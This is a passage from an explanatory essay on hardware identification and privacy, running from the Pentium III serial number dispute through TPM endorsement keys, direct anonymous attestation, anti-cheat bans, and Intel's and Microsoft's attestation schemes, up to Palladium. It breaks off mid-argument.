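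This choice made the number much harder for anyone to use, because Intel's own utility could not undo the BIOS setting. A shop that wanted the number had to ask the customer to restart the computer, find the setting in a menu that most people never saw and change it, rather than just click an icon.

Suppose that 10 per cent of an online shop's customers had a Pentium III and that one in 20 of those had gone through these steps. The shop could then read the serial number of one customer in 200. It would still need another way to recognise the other 199, and that method would work for all 200. Similarly, a software company that required the number for copy protection would lose nearly all its buyers, while making it optional would protect almost nothing.

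Company IT departments were less affected because they could change the BIOS setting when setting up their machines. Asset management, the one use that few critics had attacked, was therefore the number's most practical application. Not every manufacturer had made the same promise, and some machines still reached buyers with the number on. But Nextgov's *Intel* reported in 2000 that Intel had eventually agreed to work with PC makers to turn the number off during manufacturing, which went well beyond its January 1999 concession.

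### The case that critics overreacted

Intel and its supporters thought the campaign had singled out one number among many. *A Growing Compatibility Issue in the Digital Age* (Markoff, 1999) collected their arguments a few days after the launch. Every computer on an Ethernet, the usual kind of office network, already had a unique number in its network hardware, and Apple installed one in every iMac at the factory. Mobile phones had permanent serial numbers to prevent fraud. Engineers told Markoff that a program such as a web browser could easily find a computer's Ethernet number and send it to a website, which is close to what privacy groups feared from the Pentium III.

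Some went further and questioned whether people should expect to be anonymous. Paul Saffo of the Institute for the Future, a research group in California, distinguished a right to be left alone from a right to operate in complete secrecy. Gelsinger said it was discouraging that people saw the number as an attack on privacy when Intel was trying to achieve privacy. Others thought customers would gladly give up anonymity in return for a benefit. Paul Bandrowski, who ran a company in Buffalo that protected digital music and films from copying, told Williams that a marketer might offer half off to customers who said who they were. The offer would be worth more to the marketer if a serial number confirmed their identity.

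The Register, which had criticised Intel throughout, agreed with the company on the main point, that the number had never threatened privacy. It thought Intel had merely handled the number very badly. This view is fairly reasonable, since the number did not contain anyone's name and a determined company could already have used the Ethernet number in the same way in many offices.

In the same article, Markoff described a discovery that makes the other numbers look less reassuring. Richard Smith, a programmer in Massachusetts, found that Microsoft Word and Excel copied his computer's Ethernet number into every document he created. Microsoft's programs needed a unique label for each part of a complex document, and the Ethernet number was a convenient source of one. Network engineers had introduced the number to deliver data to the right machine, but it now also identified the computer on which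 a document was written, and users could not prevent this. CDT argued that Social Security numbers had likewise spread beyond their original purpose, since Americans have to give them in many situations that have nothing to do with social security.

Intel's number would also have reached more home computers than Ethernet numbers did. Markoff noted that Ethernet was still mainly an office technology in 1999, and most home users connected through a telephone line. Intel made about 85 per cent of the world's computer processors, so if its plan had gone ahead, most new home computers would have had a readable number within a few years, including many that had no Ethernet number.

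People had also already been harmed when their online accounts were linked to their real identities. David Sobel, one of EPIC's lawyers, had played an important part in a lawsuit over America Online's release of personal information about a sailor, which the Navy used to seek his discharge under its rules on homosexuality. No serial number was involved, and America Online knew its customer's name anyway, but the case helps to explain why a gay news site followed May's bill. The Register was probably right that the serial number would have added little to the information a careful company could already collect, but the number would have made that information cheaper to collect and let many more companies collect it.

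Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, told Markoff that the ultimate danger was a government order requiring special circuits in every chip to track identities online. Intel had introduced its number voluntarily, so customers and PC makers could press the company to change it, but they could not have switched off a number that the law required.

### Did the boycott reduce sales?

No published figures show that the campaign hurt sales of the Pentium III. The only direct evidence comes from an unnamed Intel official, who said about two weeks after the launch that the chip was selling slightly ahead of the company's forecasts. Williams, who reported this, explained that most PC buyers were businesses, which cared less about privacy than home users did and more about network security.

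This is weak evidence. Intel had an interest in saying that the chip was selling well, two weeks is a short time, and its forecasts may already have allowed for the bad publicity. Nobody can know how many more chips Intel would have sold without the dispute. But Intel would have found it difficult to hide a large fall in sales from investors, who seemed unconcerned. Its shares rose slightly on the day the boycott began, by 3/16 of a dollar to $129 1/16, according to CNNfn's *Intel reacts to privacy issue* (1999). Worry about the boycott should have pushed the price down, although Intel's concession on the same day makes the price harder to interpret.

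A boycott could not easily reduce Intel's sales, because most people buy a whole computer rather than a separate processor, and Intel's dominance left them few alternatives. The campaigners recommended the K6-III, which had no serial number and was made by Intel's main competitor, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). AMD said that it was concerned about privacy but also understood the motive for the number. It did not rule out adding one, so customers who switched had no guarantee that its next chip would be different.

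Schneier, whose criticism of the number had helped the campaign, doubted that people would pay for privacy. "Privacy never seems to sell," he told Markoff. He had a recent example in Digicash, David Chaum's company, which had filed for bankruptcy protection in 1998. Experts admired the electronic cash that Chaum, a cryptographer, had designed. It let a user show a different number to each organisation, so that the organisations could not combine their records.

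The boycott probably influenced Intel through the company's reputation and its business customers. Intel had spent years persuading the public to look for its name on computers, and the parody logo turned that name into a joke about surveillance. PC makers could see that the dispute might spread to their own brands, which could matter to them even if the campaigners persuaded few people to stop buying computers.

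### Why Intel dropped the number

Intel showed no sign of giving up the serial number in early 1999. At the Pentium III launch, Intel executives demonstrated more than a dozen security uses for it, and the company told Markoff that it was planning a wider range of features to help protect copyrighted material.

*Intel Nixes Chip-Tracking ID* (McCullagh, 2000), published in Wired on 27 April 2000, reported that Intel had left the serial number out of Willamette, its next processor. An unnamed Intel source said a management committee had made the decision after hearing from marketing, privacy and engineering staff who opposed the feature. According to the source, the benefits of the planned security features "were not sufficient to overcome the bad rep" they would bring. Intel soon confirmed the decision but gave a different explanation.

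An Intel spokesman told The Register that better technologies for security and asset management were emerging, such as those from the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, an industry group Intel had helped form. Intel officially denied that pressure from privacy groups had led it to drop the number. When The Register pressed the point, the spokesman conceded that there was "an element of negativity" around processor serial numbers.

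The argument about better technologies is not very convincing. A senior Intel insider listed them as digital certificates, smartcards, digital signatures, Ethernet-type network addresses and biometrics, and The Register noted that all of these had existed before the Pentium III. If they were good enough to replace the serial number in 2000, Intel should have explained why it had needed the number in 1999. According to McCullagh's source, Intel had also removed support for hardware digital certificates from Willamette, although banks and financial firms would have liked it. If Intel was dropping the serial number only because certificates were better, it would have had good reason to keep that support.

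Low demand is a much better explanation. Another Intel spokesman told The Register that security companies had not picked up the number, though some corporate computer managers might use it. Microsoft, which May had expected to build the number into its products, said that it had never used it and did not know of any software company that had. The second statement was not quite right, because Rainbow Technologies, which was working with Intel, had announced a product that used the number, i-Guard. But one announced product is a poor result for a feature that Intel had put in every new Pentium III for more than a year.

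It is hard to tell how much the campaign contributed to this lack of demand. Software companies had less reason to support a number that major PC makers were switching off, and the PC makers had acted during a boycott that threatened to include them. But the number was easy to fake whatever the default setting, so software companies might well have ignored it even if nobody had complained.

The timing suggests that bad publicity alone did not make Intel withdraw the number. Pressure peaked in February and March 1999, but Intel still launched the chip with the number in it and planned more such features. By April 2000 protests from American privacy groups were no longer new, although a Chinese government notice and a study for the European Parliament had added foreign critics. Intel had also learned by then that hardly anyone wanted to use the number. The unnamed source's account fits this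 best, because the source compared the damage to Intel's reputation with the small benefit of the features. If banks and software companies had come to depend on the number, Intel might have accepted the same damage and kept it.

That account comes from one anonymous source and Intel never endorsed it, so it isn't conclusive. But the official denial is hard to accept as it stands, because the source said marketing and privacy staff had argued against the feature internally, and Intel's spokesman had admitted that serial numbers had a bad reputation.

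The decision applied only to new designs. George Alfs, another Intel spokesman, told Nextgov that the company would keep the number in its Pentium III chips, so the boycott's organisers never got the recall they had demanded. Willamette went on sale as the Pentium 4 in November 2000. In a newsgroup discussion, Pyles and Tampakis (2002) quoted a statement on Intel's support website that the Pentium 4 did not support the serial number feature "introduced by the Pentium(R) III processor". Pyles took this to mean that the Pentium 4 had no serial number, but Tampakis replied that the wording did not rule out a new one.

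## The TPM endorsement key and the methods for hiding it

After the Pentium III serial number, Intel relied on the work of the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, founded in 1999. In 2003 the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) took over the alliance's work. Both are best known for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security component that holds keys, stores measurements of the software a computer loads and signs reports about them. Each TPM has its own endorsement key (EK), a key pair that shows the TPM is genuine. A website can't copy this key as it could the serial number, but it could use the key to recognise a computer just as easily.

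The engineers knew the endorsement key could identify a computer, so they looked for ways to hide it. Their original design put a trusted intermediary, the Privacy CA, between the computer and the websites it contacts. They later added direct anonymous attestation (DAA), which lets a TPM prove to a website that it is genuine without revealing which TPM it is. DAA gives much better privacy, but Windows still uses an intermediary run by Microsoft.

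### Why proving that a TPM is genuine also identifies it

Early TPMs were separate chips soldered to the motherboard, while some newer ones are part of the chipset, as Microsoft's *How Windows uses the TPM* explains. In either form, the TPM only responds to commands. It never contacts a website directly, so the PC's software carries every message in the protocols below.

Ge and Tate's *A Direct Anonymous Attestation Scheme for Embedded Devices* says that a manufacturer can create the EK inside the TPM or import it from an outside generator. The manufacturer then signs a certificate for the public half of the key. Microsoft's *Control the health of Windows devices* compares the EK to an identity card. Microsoft's *1.3.2.2 Key Attestation*, part of a protocol specification, tells programmers to assume that the EK never changes.

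The TPM can't use the EK to sign reports. *Peacock* (2026), a paper on monitoring start-up firmware, explains that a checker instead encrypts a secret with the public EK, and only the matching TPM can decrypt it. A bank could test Alice's PC this way by encrypting a random number and waiting for the PC to return it. But the bank would first need Alice's EK certificate, and so would a bookshop that ran the same test. If the two companies compared records, they would find the same certificate in both, just as they would have found the same serial number in 1999.

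Each TPM needs its own secret so that others can revoke it, but it has to look the same as every other TPM to a website. Putting one shared secret key in every TPM would stop websites from telling them apart, but Camenisch (2007), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained*, pointed out that this would fail as soon as someone extracted the key from a single chip and published it. Any program could then imitate a TPM, and websites could not reject the fakes without also rejecting every genuine TPM.

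### The Privacy CA

A Privacy CA checks the EK and then vouches for a different key in its place. The TPM makes this other key, the attestation identity key (AIK), and can make as many as its owner wants. If Alice wants to deal with her bank, the protocol runs as follows:

1. Alice's TPM generates a new AIK pair and keeps the private half.
2. Her PC sends the public AIK and the EK certificate to the Privacy CA.
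3. The Privacy CA checks the manufacturer's signature on the EK certificate and makes sure that the EK is not on its list of stolen keys.
4. The Privacy CA signs a certificate saying that the AIK belongs to a genuine TPM, without saying which. It encrypts this certificate with a one-time secret, then encrypts the secret and a fingerprint of the AIK with the public EK, and sends everything to the PC.
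5. The TPM decrypts the secret and the fingerprint. If it holds the AIK with that fingerprint, it releases the secret, and the PC uses it to unlock the certificate.
6. Later, the bank sends a nonce. The TPM signs the nonce and its software measurements with the AIK.
7. The PC sends the bank this signed report and the AIK certificate. The bank checks the certificate with the Privacy CA's public key and the report with the public AIK.

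The check in step 5 stops a cheat who owns one genuine TPM from getting certificates for keys made in software. The bank never sees the EK, so it learns only that some genuine TPM signed the report.

But the AIK can itself become an identifier. If Alice shows the same AIK to the bank and the bookshop, they can match it as easily as they could have matched the EK. She needs a separate AIK for each, and a new one for every visit if she doesn't want even the bank to link her visits. Each new AIK requires another request to the Privacy CA.

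The Privacy CA can therefore link all of a TPM's AIKs to one another. If Alice obtains 40 AIKs over three years, they look unrelated, but the Privacy CA has received all 40 with the same EK certificate. If it colludes with a website, or if its records leak, the website can identify the TPM it is dealing with, as Camenisch noted. The Privacy CA could promise to delete its records, but it has a security reason to keep them. Someone who has extracted an EK from a chip may use it to request certificates for thousands of fake TPMs, and the Privacy CA can notice this only by counting the requests made with each EK.

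It was also unclear who would run a Privacy CA. According to Camenisch, it has to be online whenever a TPM needs a new certificate, yet be as secure as an ordinary certificate authority that works offline. Computer owners were unlikely to pay for the service. A bank, an advertising company or a software company might have paid for it, but their customers had good reason not to want these companies to hold the records.

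### Direct anonymous attestation

The first TPM specification drew strong criticism from privacy groups and data protection authorities. Three cryptographers, Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, then designed DAA, which the TCG included in version 1.2 of the specification. They started from group signatures, which let a member sign for a group without giving a name. In an ordinary group signature scheme, a manager can find out who signed, but Ge and Tate note that no one has that power in DAA.

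DAA still needs an intermediary, the issuer, but the TPM normally has to deal with it only once. The TPM first creates a secret number, f. According to *On a Possible Privacy Flaw in Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)* (Leung, Chen and Mitchell, 2007), it calculates f from a secret seed and the issuer's long-term public key. The TPM uses its EK to show the issuer that it is genuine, and the issuer then signs f without seeing it. The resulting credential serves as a certificate.

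In the original scheme, the issuer publishes a very large number n, the product of two primes that it keeps secret, along with three other numbers, R, S and Z. In simplified form, a credential on f consists of three numbers, A, e and v, for which

A^e × R^f × S^v = Z (mod n).

"Mod n" means that only the remainder after dividing by n counts. To find A, someone has to take an e-th root mod n, which is practical only for a person who knows the two primes. The TPM and the issuer can therefore create the credential together:

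1. The TPM picks a random number v₁ and sends U = R^f × S^v₁. The random part hides f.
2. The issuer chooses e and v₂, finds the A for which A^e × U × S^v₂ = Z, and returns A, e and v₂.
3. Adding v₁ and v₂ gives v, and the credential is complete.

Alice can't show this credential to the bank as it is, because the issuer knows A and would recognise it if the bank asked. For each attestation, her PC therefore multiplies A by S raised to a new random number. The result looks different every time, and a matching change to v keeps the equation true. The PC and the TPM then convince the bank that they know values of e, f and v that satisfy it, without disclosing any of them.

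### How a TPM can prove that it knows f

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, suppose a TPM has the secret f = 7 and must prove that it holds the solution of 2^f = 13 (mod 23). The equation is true for f = 7 because 2^7 is 128, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. The powers of 2 mod 23 repeat every 11 steps, so exponents can be reduced mod 11.

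1. The TPM picks a random number r, say 4, and sends t = 2^4 = 16.
2. The bank picks a random challenge c, say 3.
3. The TPM replies with s = r + c × f = 4 + 21 = 25, which is 3 mod 11.
4. The bank checks that 2^s equals t × 13^c. The left side is 2^3 = 8. The right side is 16 × 2,197 = 35,152, which also leaves 8 when divided by 23.

A cheat who doesn't know f can choose t to suit one challenge, but will fail if the bank picks a different one. Anyone who can answer two challenges for the same t can work out f. With t = 16, the right answer to challenge 3 is 3, and to challenge 5 it is 4 + 35 = 39, or 6 mod 11. The answers differ by 3 and the challenges by 2, so 2 × f = 3 (mod 11), and f is 7. A cheat has a 1 in 11 chance of guessing the challenge here, but real parameters allow far too many challenges for guessing to work.

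The bank learns nothing about f from the exchange, because the random r makes every value of s equally likely, whatever f is. The bank could even have produced a record like this by itself, by choosing c and s and then calculating the t that fits.

The actual DAA proof covers several unknowns at once. The PC calculates c by hashing t with the message, so the proof needs no live challenge and becomes a signature on the message. If the message includes the bank's nonce, the bank can tell that the signature isn't a replay of an old one.

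The TPM is slow, so it does the calculations that involve f and leaves as much of the rest as possible to the PC. Camenisch explained that malicious software on the PC can't attest without the TPM, but it can destroy Alice's anonymity by attaching an identifier to every message it sends. Once she removes the software, her later attestations are anonymous again.

### The same secret, a different pseudonym at each site

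Complete anonymity would be inconvenient for many website operators, who want to recognise regular customers or keep out people they have banned. DAA therefore has the TPM calculate a pseudonym, N = B^f, where B is a number called the base. The proof shows that the pseudonym was calculated from the same f as the one in the credential, so Alice can't invent a pseudonym.

Suppose the bookshop uses base 2 and the bank uses base 3, again mod 23. Alice's TPM has f = 7, and another customer, Bob, has a TPM with f = 4.

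| | Alice's TPM (f = 7) | Bob's TPM (f = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonym at the bookshop (base 2) | 13 | 16 |
| Pseudonym at the bank (base 3) | 2 | 12 |

The bookshop sees 13 whenever Alice returns, and the bank sees 2. Each can recognise her computer, but if they compare records, they cannot tell whether the bookshop's customer 13 is the bank's customer 2 or its customer 12.

With numbers this small, they could try each possible exponent, find that 2^7 = 13, and then calculate 3^7 = 2. Real TPMs use much larger numbers. One kind of elliptic curve that TPMs use for DAA has 256-bit numbers, which allow about 10^77 possible secrets. Nobody knows a practical way to find f from a pseudonym of that size.

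This works much better than hashing the Pentium III serial number with each site's name, which anyone with a list of serial numbers could undo. The TPM never reveals f, even to the issuer, so nobody can compile a list of f values without breaking into the chips.

The choice of base determines which visits a website can link. If the TPM picks a random base each time, even a single site cannot link two visits. If the base comes from the site's name, the site can link all of them. Ge and Tate suggested combining the server's name with the date, so that a site could link visits on the same day but not on different days.

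A website can refuse random bases, so Alice may have to accept a lasting pseudonym there. Her software also has to check that the base comes from that site's name, because if the bookshop and the bank both asked for base 2, both would see the same pseudonym, 13. Intel's engineers had dealt with the same trick in their patent on site-specific processor numbers.

### How a website can reject a stolen secret

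If someone breaks open Alice's TPM and extracts her secret, any program with the secret can imitate a genuine TPM. Once the secret becomes public, websites can add it to a blacklist. The bookshop calculates 2^7 = 13 and turns away customer 13, while the bank calculates 3^7 = 2 and turns away customer 2. Publishing the secret also ends Alice's privacy retroactively, since anyone with both companies' old records can do the same calculations to find her in them.

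This doesn't help against a thief who keeps the secret private and sells access to it. A site that uses the same base throughout may still notice that one pseudonym has appeared far too often, say 5,000 times in a day. Random bases give visitors full anonymity, but a thief can then use one stolen secret to pose as any number of different TPMs, and the site can't notice until somebody publishes the secret. Camenisch treated the choice between the two as a question of risk management.

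Brickell and Li later designed Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a more efficient relative of DAA that handles unpublished secrets better. *One TPM to Bind Them All*, by Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, describes how a service can use one of a device's signatures to revoke it without knowing its secret or its identity. Suppose the bank catches a cheat whose signature has base 3 and pseudonym 2. It puts that pair on a revocation list, and every device that signs later must also prove that 3 raised to its own secret is not 2. Bob's TPM gets 12, so it can prove this, but Alice's gets 2, so it can't. Each entry on the list requires another proof, so a service with 10,000 revoked signatures would require 10,000 extra proofs with every new signature.

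Intel had once given every Pentium III a number visible to all websites, but from 2008 it built EPID, which uses anonymous keys, into its chipsets. In 2016 it said it had shipped more than 2.4 billion EPID keys.

### An issuer that marks its credentials

In 2007 a researcher named Rudolph found a way for a dishonest issuer to track people who used DAA, without breaking its mathematics. The issuer has a long-term public key but creates credentials with shorter-term keys. To check a signature, a website has to know which shorter-term key the issuer used. If the issuer uses a different one for every TPM, that key identifies the TPM.

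The issuer also learns each TPM's EK when the TPM joins, so it can record which key it used for each EK. A colluding bank tells the issuer which key came with Alice's signature, and the issuer looks up her EK. Alice can't detect this because she sees only her own credential.

Leung and colleagues replied that such tracking would be hard on a large scale. An issuer with a million customers would need a million keys, and any honest website or public directory would soon notice them. If websites got the keys from a directory, a colluding site might also have to test a signature against all million keys to find the right one, which Leung and colleagues called computationally infeasible.

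The argument about detection is strong, but the one about computation is weaker. If each test takes 10 milliseconds, a million tests take less than three hours. That is too slow to do for every customer who logs in, but an investigator could do it for a single signature. Rudolph had also assumed that the customer's PC sends the key along with the signature, in which case no search is necessary.

Leung and colleagues accepted that tracking a few people was much more likely to succeed than tracking many. An issuer can track one person with only two keys, one for that person and one for everyone else. This is a serious weakness because the people most likely to be tracked, such as dissidents, are also those who most need anonymity.

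One proposed repair was for an outside certificate authority to approve every issuer key, but everyone would have to trust it not to approve too many. Another was for an auditor to publish how many TPMs have credentials from each key. Alice could then see whether her TPM shares its issuer key with 1,000 others, enough to hide among, or with only three, which would leave her easier to identify. In the simplest version, Alice would have to show the auditor her EK, but the auditor would not learn which other keys her TPM used.

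### Flaws in TPM 2.0

The next major version of the standard, TPM 2.0, replaced the original DAA arithmetic with faster elliptic curves. In 2017 Camenisch and colleagues collected several problems with the standard's commands. The published proof that nobody could forge an attestation contained an error, and the commands as written seemed to make a correct proof impossible. Security against forgery was therefore unproven, though this did not mean that anyone had forged an attestation.

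The commands also let software on the PC submit any base and learn the value of that base raised to f. Cryptographers call this a static Diffie-Hellman oracle. In the small example, the software submits base 3, and the TPM picks r = 4 and returns 3^4, which is 12 mod 23. The software then obtains the answer s = 3 to challenge 3, as before. It divides 3^3 by 12, which gives 8 mod 23, and takes the cube root by raising 8 to the fourth power. The result is 2, Alice's pseudonym for base 3.

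One result doesn't reveal f, but the software can submit it as a new base and repeat the process, and a long series of results makes f easier to find. On a curve that should offer 128 bits of security, the attack can reduce the security to 85 bits, which makes finding f about nine trillion times easier. Finding f would still be an enormous task, and the full reduction requires a very long series of requests to a slow chip.

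The effect on privacy was more practical. Suppose Alice signed something anonymously last year with a random base, and malware infects her PC today. The malware submits the old base to her TPM and compares the result with the pseudonym in the old signature. If they match, Alice made the signature. An attacker who had collected anonymous signatures for years could test all of them against her computer after infecting it once.

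The first proposed repairs caused new problems. Xi and other researchers proposed that the TPM add a random number of its own to each signature to prevent forgery. But a dishonest TPM could insert an identifier instead, and nobody could tell from the signature. Having the TPM calculate each base by hashing a name would have stopped software from choosing bases freely, but it would also have broken some DAA schemes and EPID's method of revoking signatures. Camenisch and colleagues proposed commands that avoided both problems with only small changes to the standard. By the time they published, the TCG had adopted some of the changes and was reviewing the others.

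All the DAA schemes in the standards at that time relied on the TPM to follow the protocol, so a TPM built to violate it would have been a problem even if the commands had no flaws. A manufacturer, or someone who had infiltrated one, could build TPMs that hid an identifier in values that look random. Users, including governments that distrust foreign chipmakers, can send commands to a TPM and read the responses, but they can't inspect the code inside it.

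A protocol published in 2017 divides the key between the TPM and the PC, and the PC does most of the proof. The PC's randomness removes any message that the TPM hides. Its designers estimated that signing would take less than 40 milliseconds, but the protocol needs larger changes to the TPM. Alice would still have to trust the software on her PC, but she can choose and examine that software, unlike the TPM's.

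### Endorsement keys in Windows and in companies

TPM makers have sold hundreds of millions of chips that support DAA, but Windows attestation uses AIKs and an intermediary. Microsoft now runs that intermediary itself, a job that nobody had an obvious reason to take on. Microsoft acknowledges that someone could in theory track a device by its EK certificate, which is unique and never changes. Windows therefore creates an AIK, and a Microsoft cloud service checks the EK and issues the AIK certificate.

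According to Microsoft, Windows can create separate AIKs for different purposes, so that the organisations checking them can't cooperate to track one device. That protects Alice from her bank and her bookshop, but not from Microsoft, which receives the EK certificate. Microsoft gives no sign of using the certificate to track people, and it already knows many Windows users through their accounts, so it may learn little more from the certificate. If Microsoft keeps the records, a court or an intruder could still use them to track people.

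Companies also use the EK openly as an identifier. Microsoft describes a setting in which a company's certificate server accepts a device only if its public EK is on an administrator's list. The list is a directory of files, each named after the hash of one key. Intel once suggested using the Pentium III serial number for this kind of asset management, but an EK works better because an employee can't fake one.

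The system also depends on several companies keeping accurate records. After a Windows update in July 2026 changed how Windows handled EKs and AIKs, some healthy work computers failed their company's security checks, according to Patch My PC's *Why Intune devices became noncompliant after the July Windows update*. Microsoft confirmed that its code was at fault and released a fix.

### Bans in online games

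Home users are probably most likely to notice their TPM when they play online games. A player banned for cheating can open a new account, so game companies try to ban the computer as well. Cheaters respond by disguising the computer's network address and other hardware numbers. An EK would be much harder to disguise, because software can't fake one. The Trusted Computing Group recommends the TPM to game companies for another reason: together with Secure Boot, a firmware feature that blocks unapproved start-up software, it ensures that a PC loads only trusted software.

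In 2021 Riot Games began to require a TPM for its shooting game Valorant on Windows 11. Tom's Hardware's *Valorant Enforcing TPM on Windows 11 PCs to Keep Cheaters at Bay* reported that Riot could now ban a PC through the permanent RSA key in its TPM, but Digital Trends called the link to hardware bans speculation because Riot had not explained how its anti-cheat program, Vanguard, used the TPM.

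Riot has since confirmed that it suspends hardware, but not that it does so by EK. *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space*, a July 2026 article by Vanguard developer Koskinas, mentions cheats who try to get round their hardware suspensions. It also lists the TPM among the settings that let players run Vanguard only while they play, instead of from the moment the PC starts, and says that 35 per cent of players already meet all the requirements. Banning by EK would be feasible, because any Windows program with administrator rights can read the public half of the key, and Vanguard has even greater access.

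The rules for Call of Duty are much clearer. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026) announced in June that PCs would have to pass Microsoft's remote attestation, which requires a working TPM, to use all of the game's playlists. Players whose PCs fail can use only one playlist in each of two games and can't play with people on consoles or on PCs that have passed. If one PC in a party fails, the whole party fails. Weinberg warned in 2000 that websites might refuse to serve people who switched off their serial number, and Activision now does much the same to people who switch off their TPM.

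Activision does not describe this as a way to identify players. Such a check only has to show that the PC started with approved software, so it could work without a lasting identifier. In *Microsoft's new gaming anti-cheat could ping your PC to the cloud*, Sims still expected privacy concerns because participating PCs contact Microsoft's servers when they start.

Honest players can fail the check too. Activision accepted that some failures came from faulty hardware or firmware, including certain versions of AMD's TPM software, and that only the manufacturers could fix them. *Intel PTT EK certificate service returns 404* (lag_of_duty, 2026), a post on Microsoft's support site, describes a PC with an Intel processor that passed every local test. Intel's server had no certificate for the PC's EK, so Microsoft would not issue an AIK certificate. The owner therefore had no way to prove that the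 TPM was genuine and could not pass Call of Duty's check. This is one user's account, but it fits the way the system works.

Such requirements are easier to impose now than in 1999, because most players already have the hardware. Epic Games, which has its own TPM requirement for Fortnite, said about 95 per cent of the game's PC players had computers that could run Windows 11, which needs a TPM.

DAA would suit game bans well. If Valorant used a base derived from its own name, it could ban a pseudonym and recognise the same PC under any new account, but the PC would have a different pseudonym in another game. A ban by EK relies on a value that is the same for every company, so companies could share a blacklist and match their players' records. Either ban would still affect someone who later bought the computer second-hand.

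### Intel's return to per-machine certificates

Intel used EPID mainly to attest SGX, a processor feature that runs a program in a protected area of memory, which even the operating system can't read. A customer who rents a server can ask for an attestation that the protected program is genuine before sending it any secrets. With EPID, Intel's online service checked these attestations, and the customer learned that the processor was genuine but not which processor it was.

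For servers, Intel has now replaced this scheme with ordinary signatures and a certificate for each machine. It shut down the EPID service on 2 April 2025, according to Intel's *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID*, and its more recent products support only the replacement. The change began earlier in the hardware. Intel told its customers that the third generation of Xeon Scalable server processors could not use EPID. According to Intel, the newer scheme also covers every Intel product with TDX, a feature that protects a whole virtual machine.

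In the replacement, Intel issues a certificate for a key that belongs to a particular processor or server. The server signs its attestations with a key that this certificate vouches for, and customers can check the signatures themselves instead of asking Intel each time. enclaive's *DCAP Attestation Framework*, documentation from a company that sells protected cloud computing, explains that the system also uses a unique platform identifier. The server can encrypt this identifier so that only Intel's certificate service can read it, which protects it from eavesdroppers but still lets Intel identify the machine.

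Armin, a developer who asked about the new scheme on Intel's forum, wrote that he understood he was losing some privacy guarantees. Intel said it closed the old service because many of the products that used it had reached the end of their support, and because it wanted to concentrate on newer ones. It did not say that EPID had failed to protect anyone's privacy.

The change makes sense for data centres. A cloud company already knows which servers it owns, and a server's certificate does not normally reveal which person is using it. Companies that check their own attestations also no longer depend on an Intel service being online. But the certificates let customers link attestations from the same machine. A customer who rents 500 virtual machines and receives 60 different certificates can tell that they run on about 60 servers, and two customers who compare certificates can find out whether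 they share a server.

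## Microsoft's Palladium and the dispute over who controls a computer

Direct anonymous attestation can hide which computer signed a report, but the report still shows what software that computer is running. Revealing this information was the main objection to Palladium, a plan Microsoft announced in June 2002 for a protected part of Windows that relied on trusted hardware. Critics expected banks, websites and software companies to use Palladium to dictate what software people could run on their own PCs.

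Microsoft never finished Palladium. It renamed the plan the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB) in January 2003, began redesigning it in 2004 and left almost all of it out of the next version of Windows. Two decades later, the harms its critics described are uncommon on PCs, but some are common on phones.

### A second system beside Windows

John Manferdelli, who ran the project, said in an interview published that July (Microsoft, 2002) that it had begun about four years earlier, when a few employees were trying to protect online films from copying. They came to think the same design could protect many other kinds of data.

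Palladium's designers thought that an operating system like Windows was too big to make secure. *A Trusted Open Platform* (England, Lampson, Manferdelli and colleagues, 2003) explained that such systems contain tens of millions of lines of code, and that a single mistake could let an attacker get past every password and permission. The designers therefore planned a second, much smaller system that would run beside Windows on the same PC.

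Microsoft called Palladium's kernel, the core program that manages the others, the nexus. Peter Biddle, who had worked on Palladium since 1997, told a cryptography mailing list in August 2002 that the nexus would start after Windows, possibly days later. Programs that needed protection would run on the nexus, and everything else would run on Windows as before. Anyone could write a nexus, subject to licensing terms that Microsoft had not yet announced, and the computer's owner would choose which one to run.

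The small system was to have four features:

- The processor and chipset would isolate each protected program's memory, so that neither Windows nor another protected program could read it.
- Sealed storage would encrypt data so that only particular programs on that PC could open it.
- Keyboards would encrypt what the user typed until it reached the protected side, and protected programs could show information on the screen without other software reading it.
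- Remote attestation would let a program prove to another computer what it was. In an interview that Microsoft (2003) published in May, Bryan Willman, one of the designers, compared this to a notary, who checks who signed a document but not whether the document is any good.

A security chip, which Microsoft expected to be the next version of the TPM, would hold the keys. In its July 2003 technical FAQ, Microsoft (2003) explained why the chip would not repeat the problem of the Pentium III serial number. Software could read the chip's identifying public key only with the owner's permission, and only once each time the PC was switched on. Independent companies would issue pseudonyms to use instead of the key, much as a Privacy CA does.

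Palladium would protect against hostile software but not against someone with tools and physical access to the PC. Such a person might extract the PC's keys, but those keys would not open files sealed on any other machine.

### What would happen to one document

Suppose Alice writes a contract in a protected editor and wants Bob and Carol to be able to read it but not copy it. Palladium would identify the editor by its code ID, a hash of the program.

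1. Alice's editor encrypts the contract with a random key and asks the system to seal the key for program 3F9A. The system encrypts the key together with that code ID, using a secret that never leaves her PC.
2. The next day, the editor asks for the key. The system checks that the request comes from 3F9A and hands it over. A virus has a different code ID, as does a copy of the editor that a virus has altered, so both get an error.
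3. If a thief copies the sealed file to another PC, unsealing fails whatever program the thief uses, because only Alice's PC has the secret.
4. To send the contract to Bob, Alice's company server first sends his PC a nonce. His copy of the editor has the nonce and its code ID signed with his PC's attestation key.
5. The server checks the signature, finds 3F9A and sends the contract, encrypted so that only Bob's protected editor can read it. The editor seals it on his PC and does not let him copy it.
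6. Carol uses a rival word processor that could display the contract perfectly well. Her PC signs a different code ID, and the server refuses to send the contract. If she alters the code ID, the signature no longer matches. If she declines to attest, the server refuses her as well.

The hash check gives the same result for the virus in step 2 and Carol's word processor in step 6, since it shows only that neither program's hash is 3F9A. A security update would also change the editor's hash. England and colleagues proposed that the old version reseal its secrets for a new version with a valid publisher's signature, or that an administrator type in the new code ID.

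### How attestation lets outsiders demand particular software

Carol's refusal is the first step in the critics' argument, which Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, made most clearly. In *Trusted Computing*, published in October 2003, he pointed out that some banks already "required" Microsoft's browser, but that customers could use another browser and set it to identify itself as Microsoft's. People had done the same when Microsoft's MSN website briefly turned other browsers away. Websites could not tell the difference, so they could not reliably impose a browser on anyone, but attestation would let them do so.

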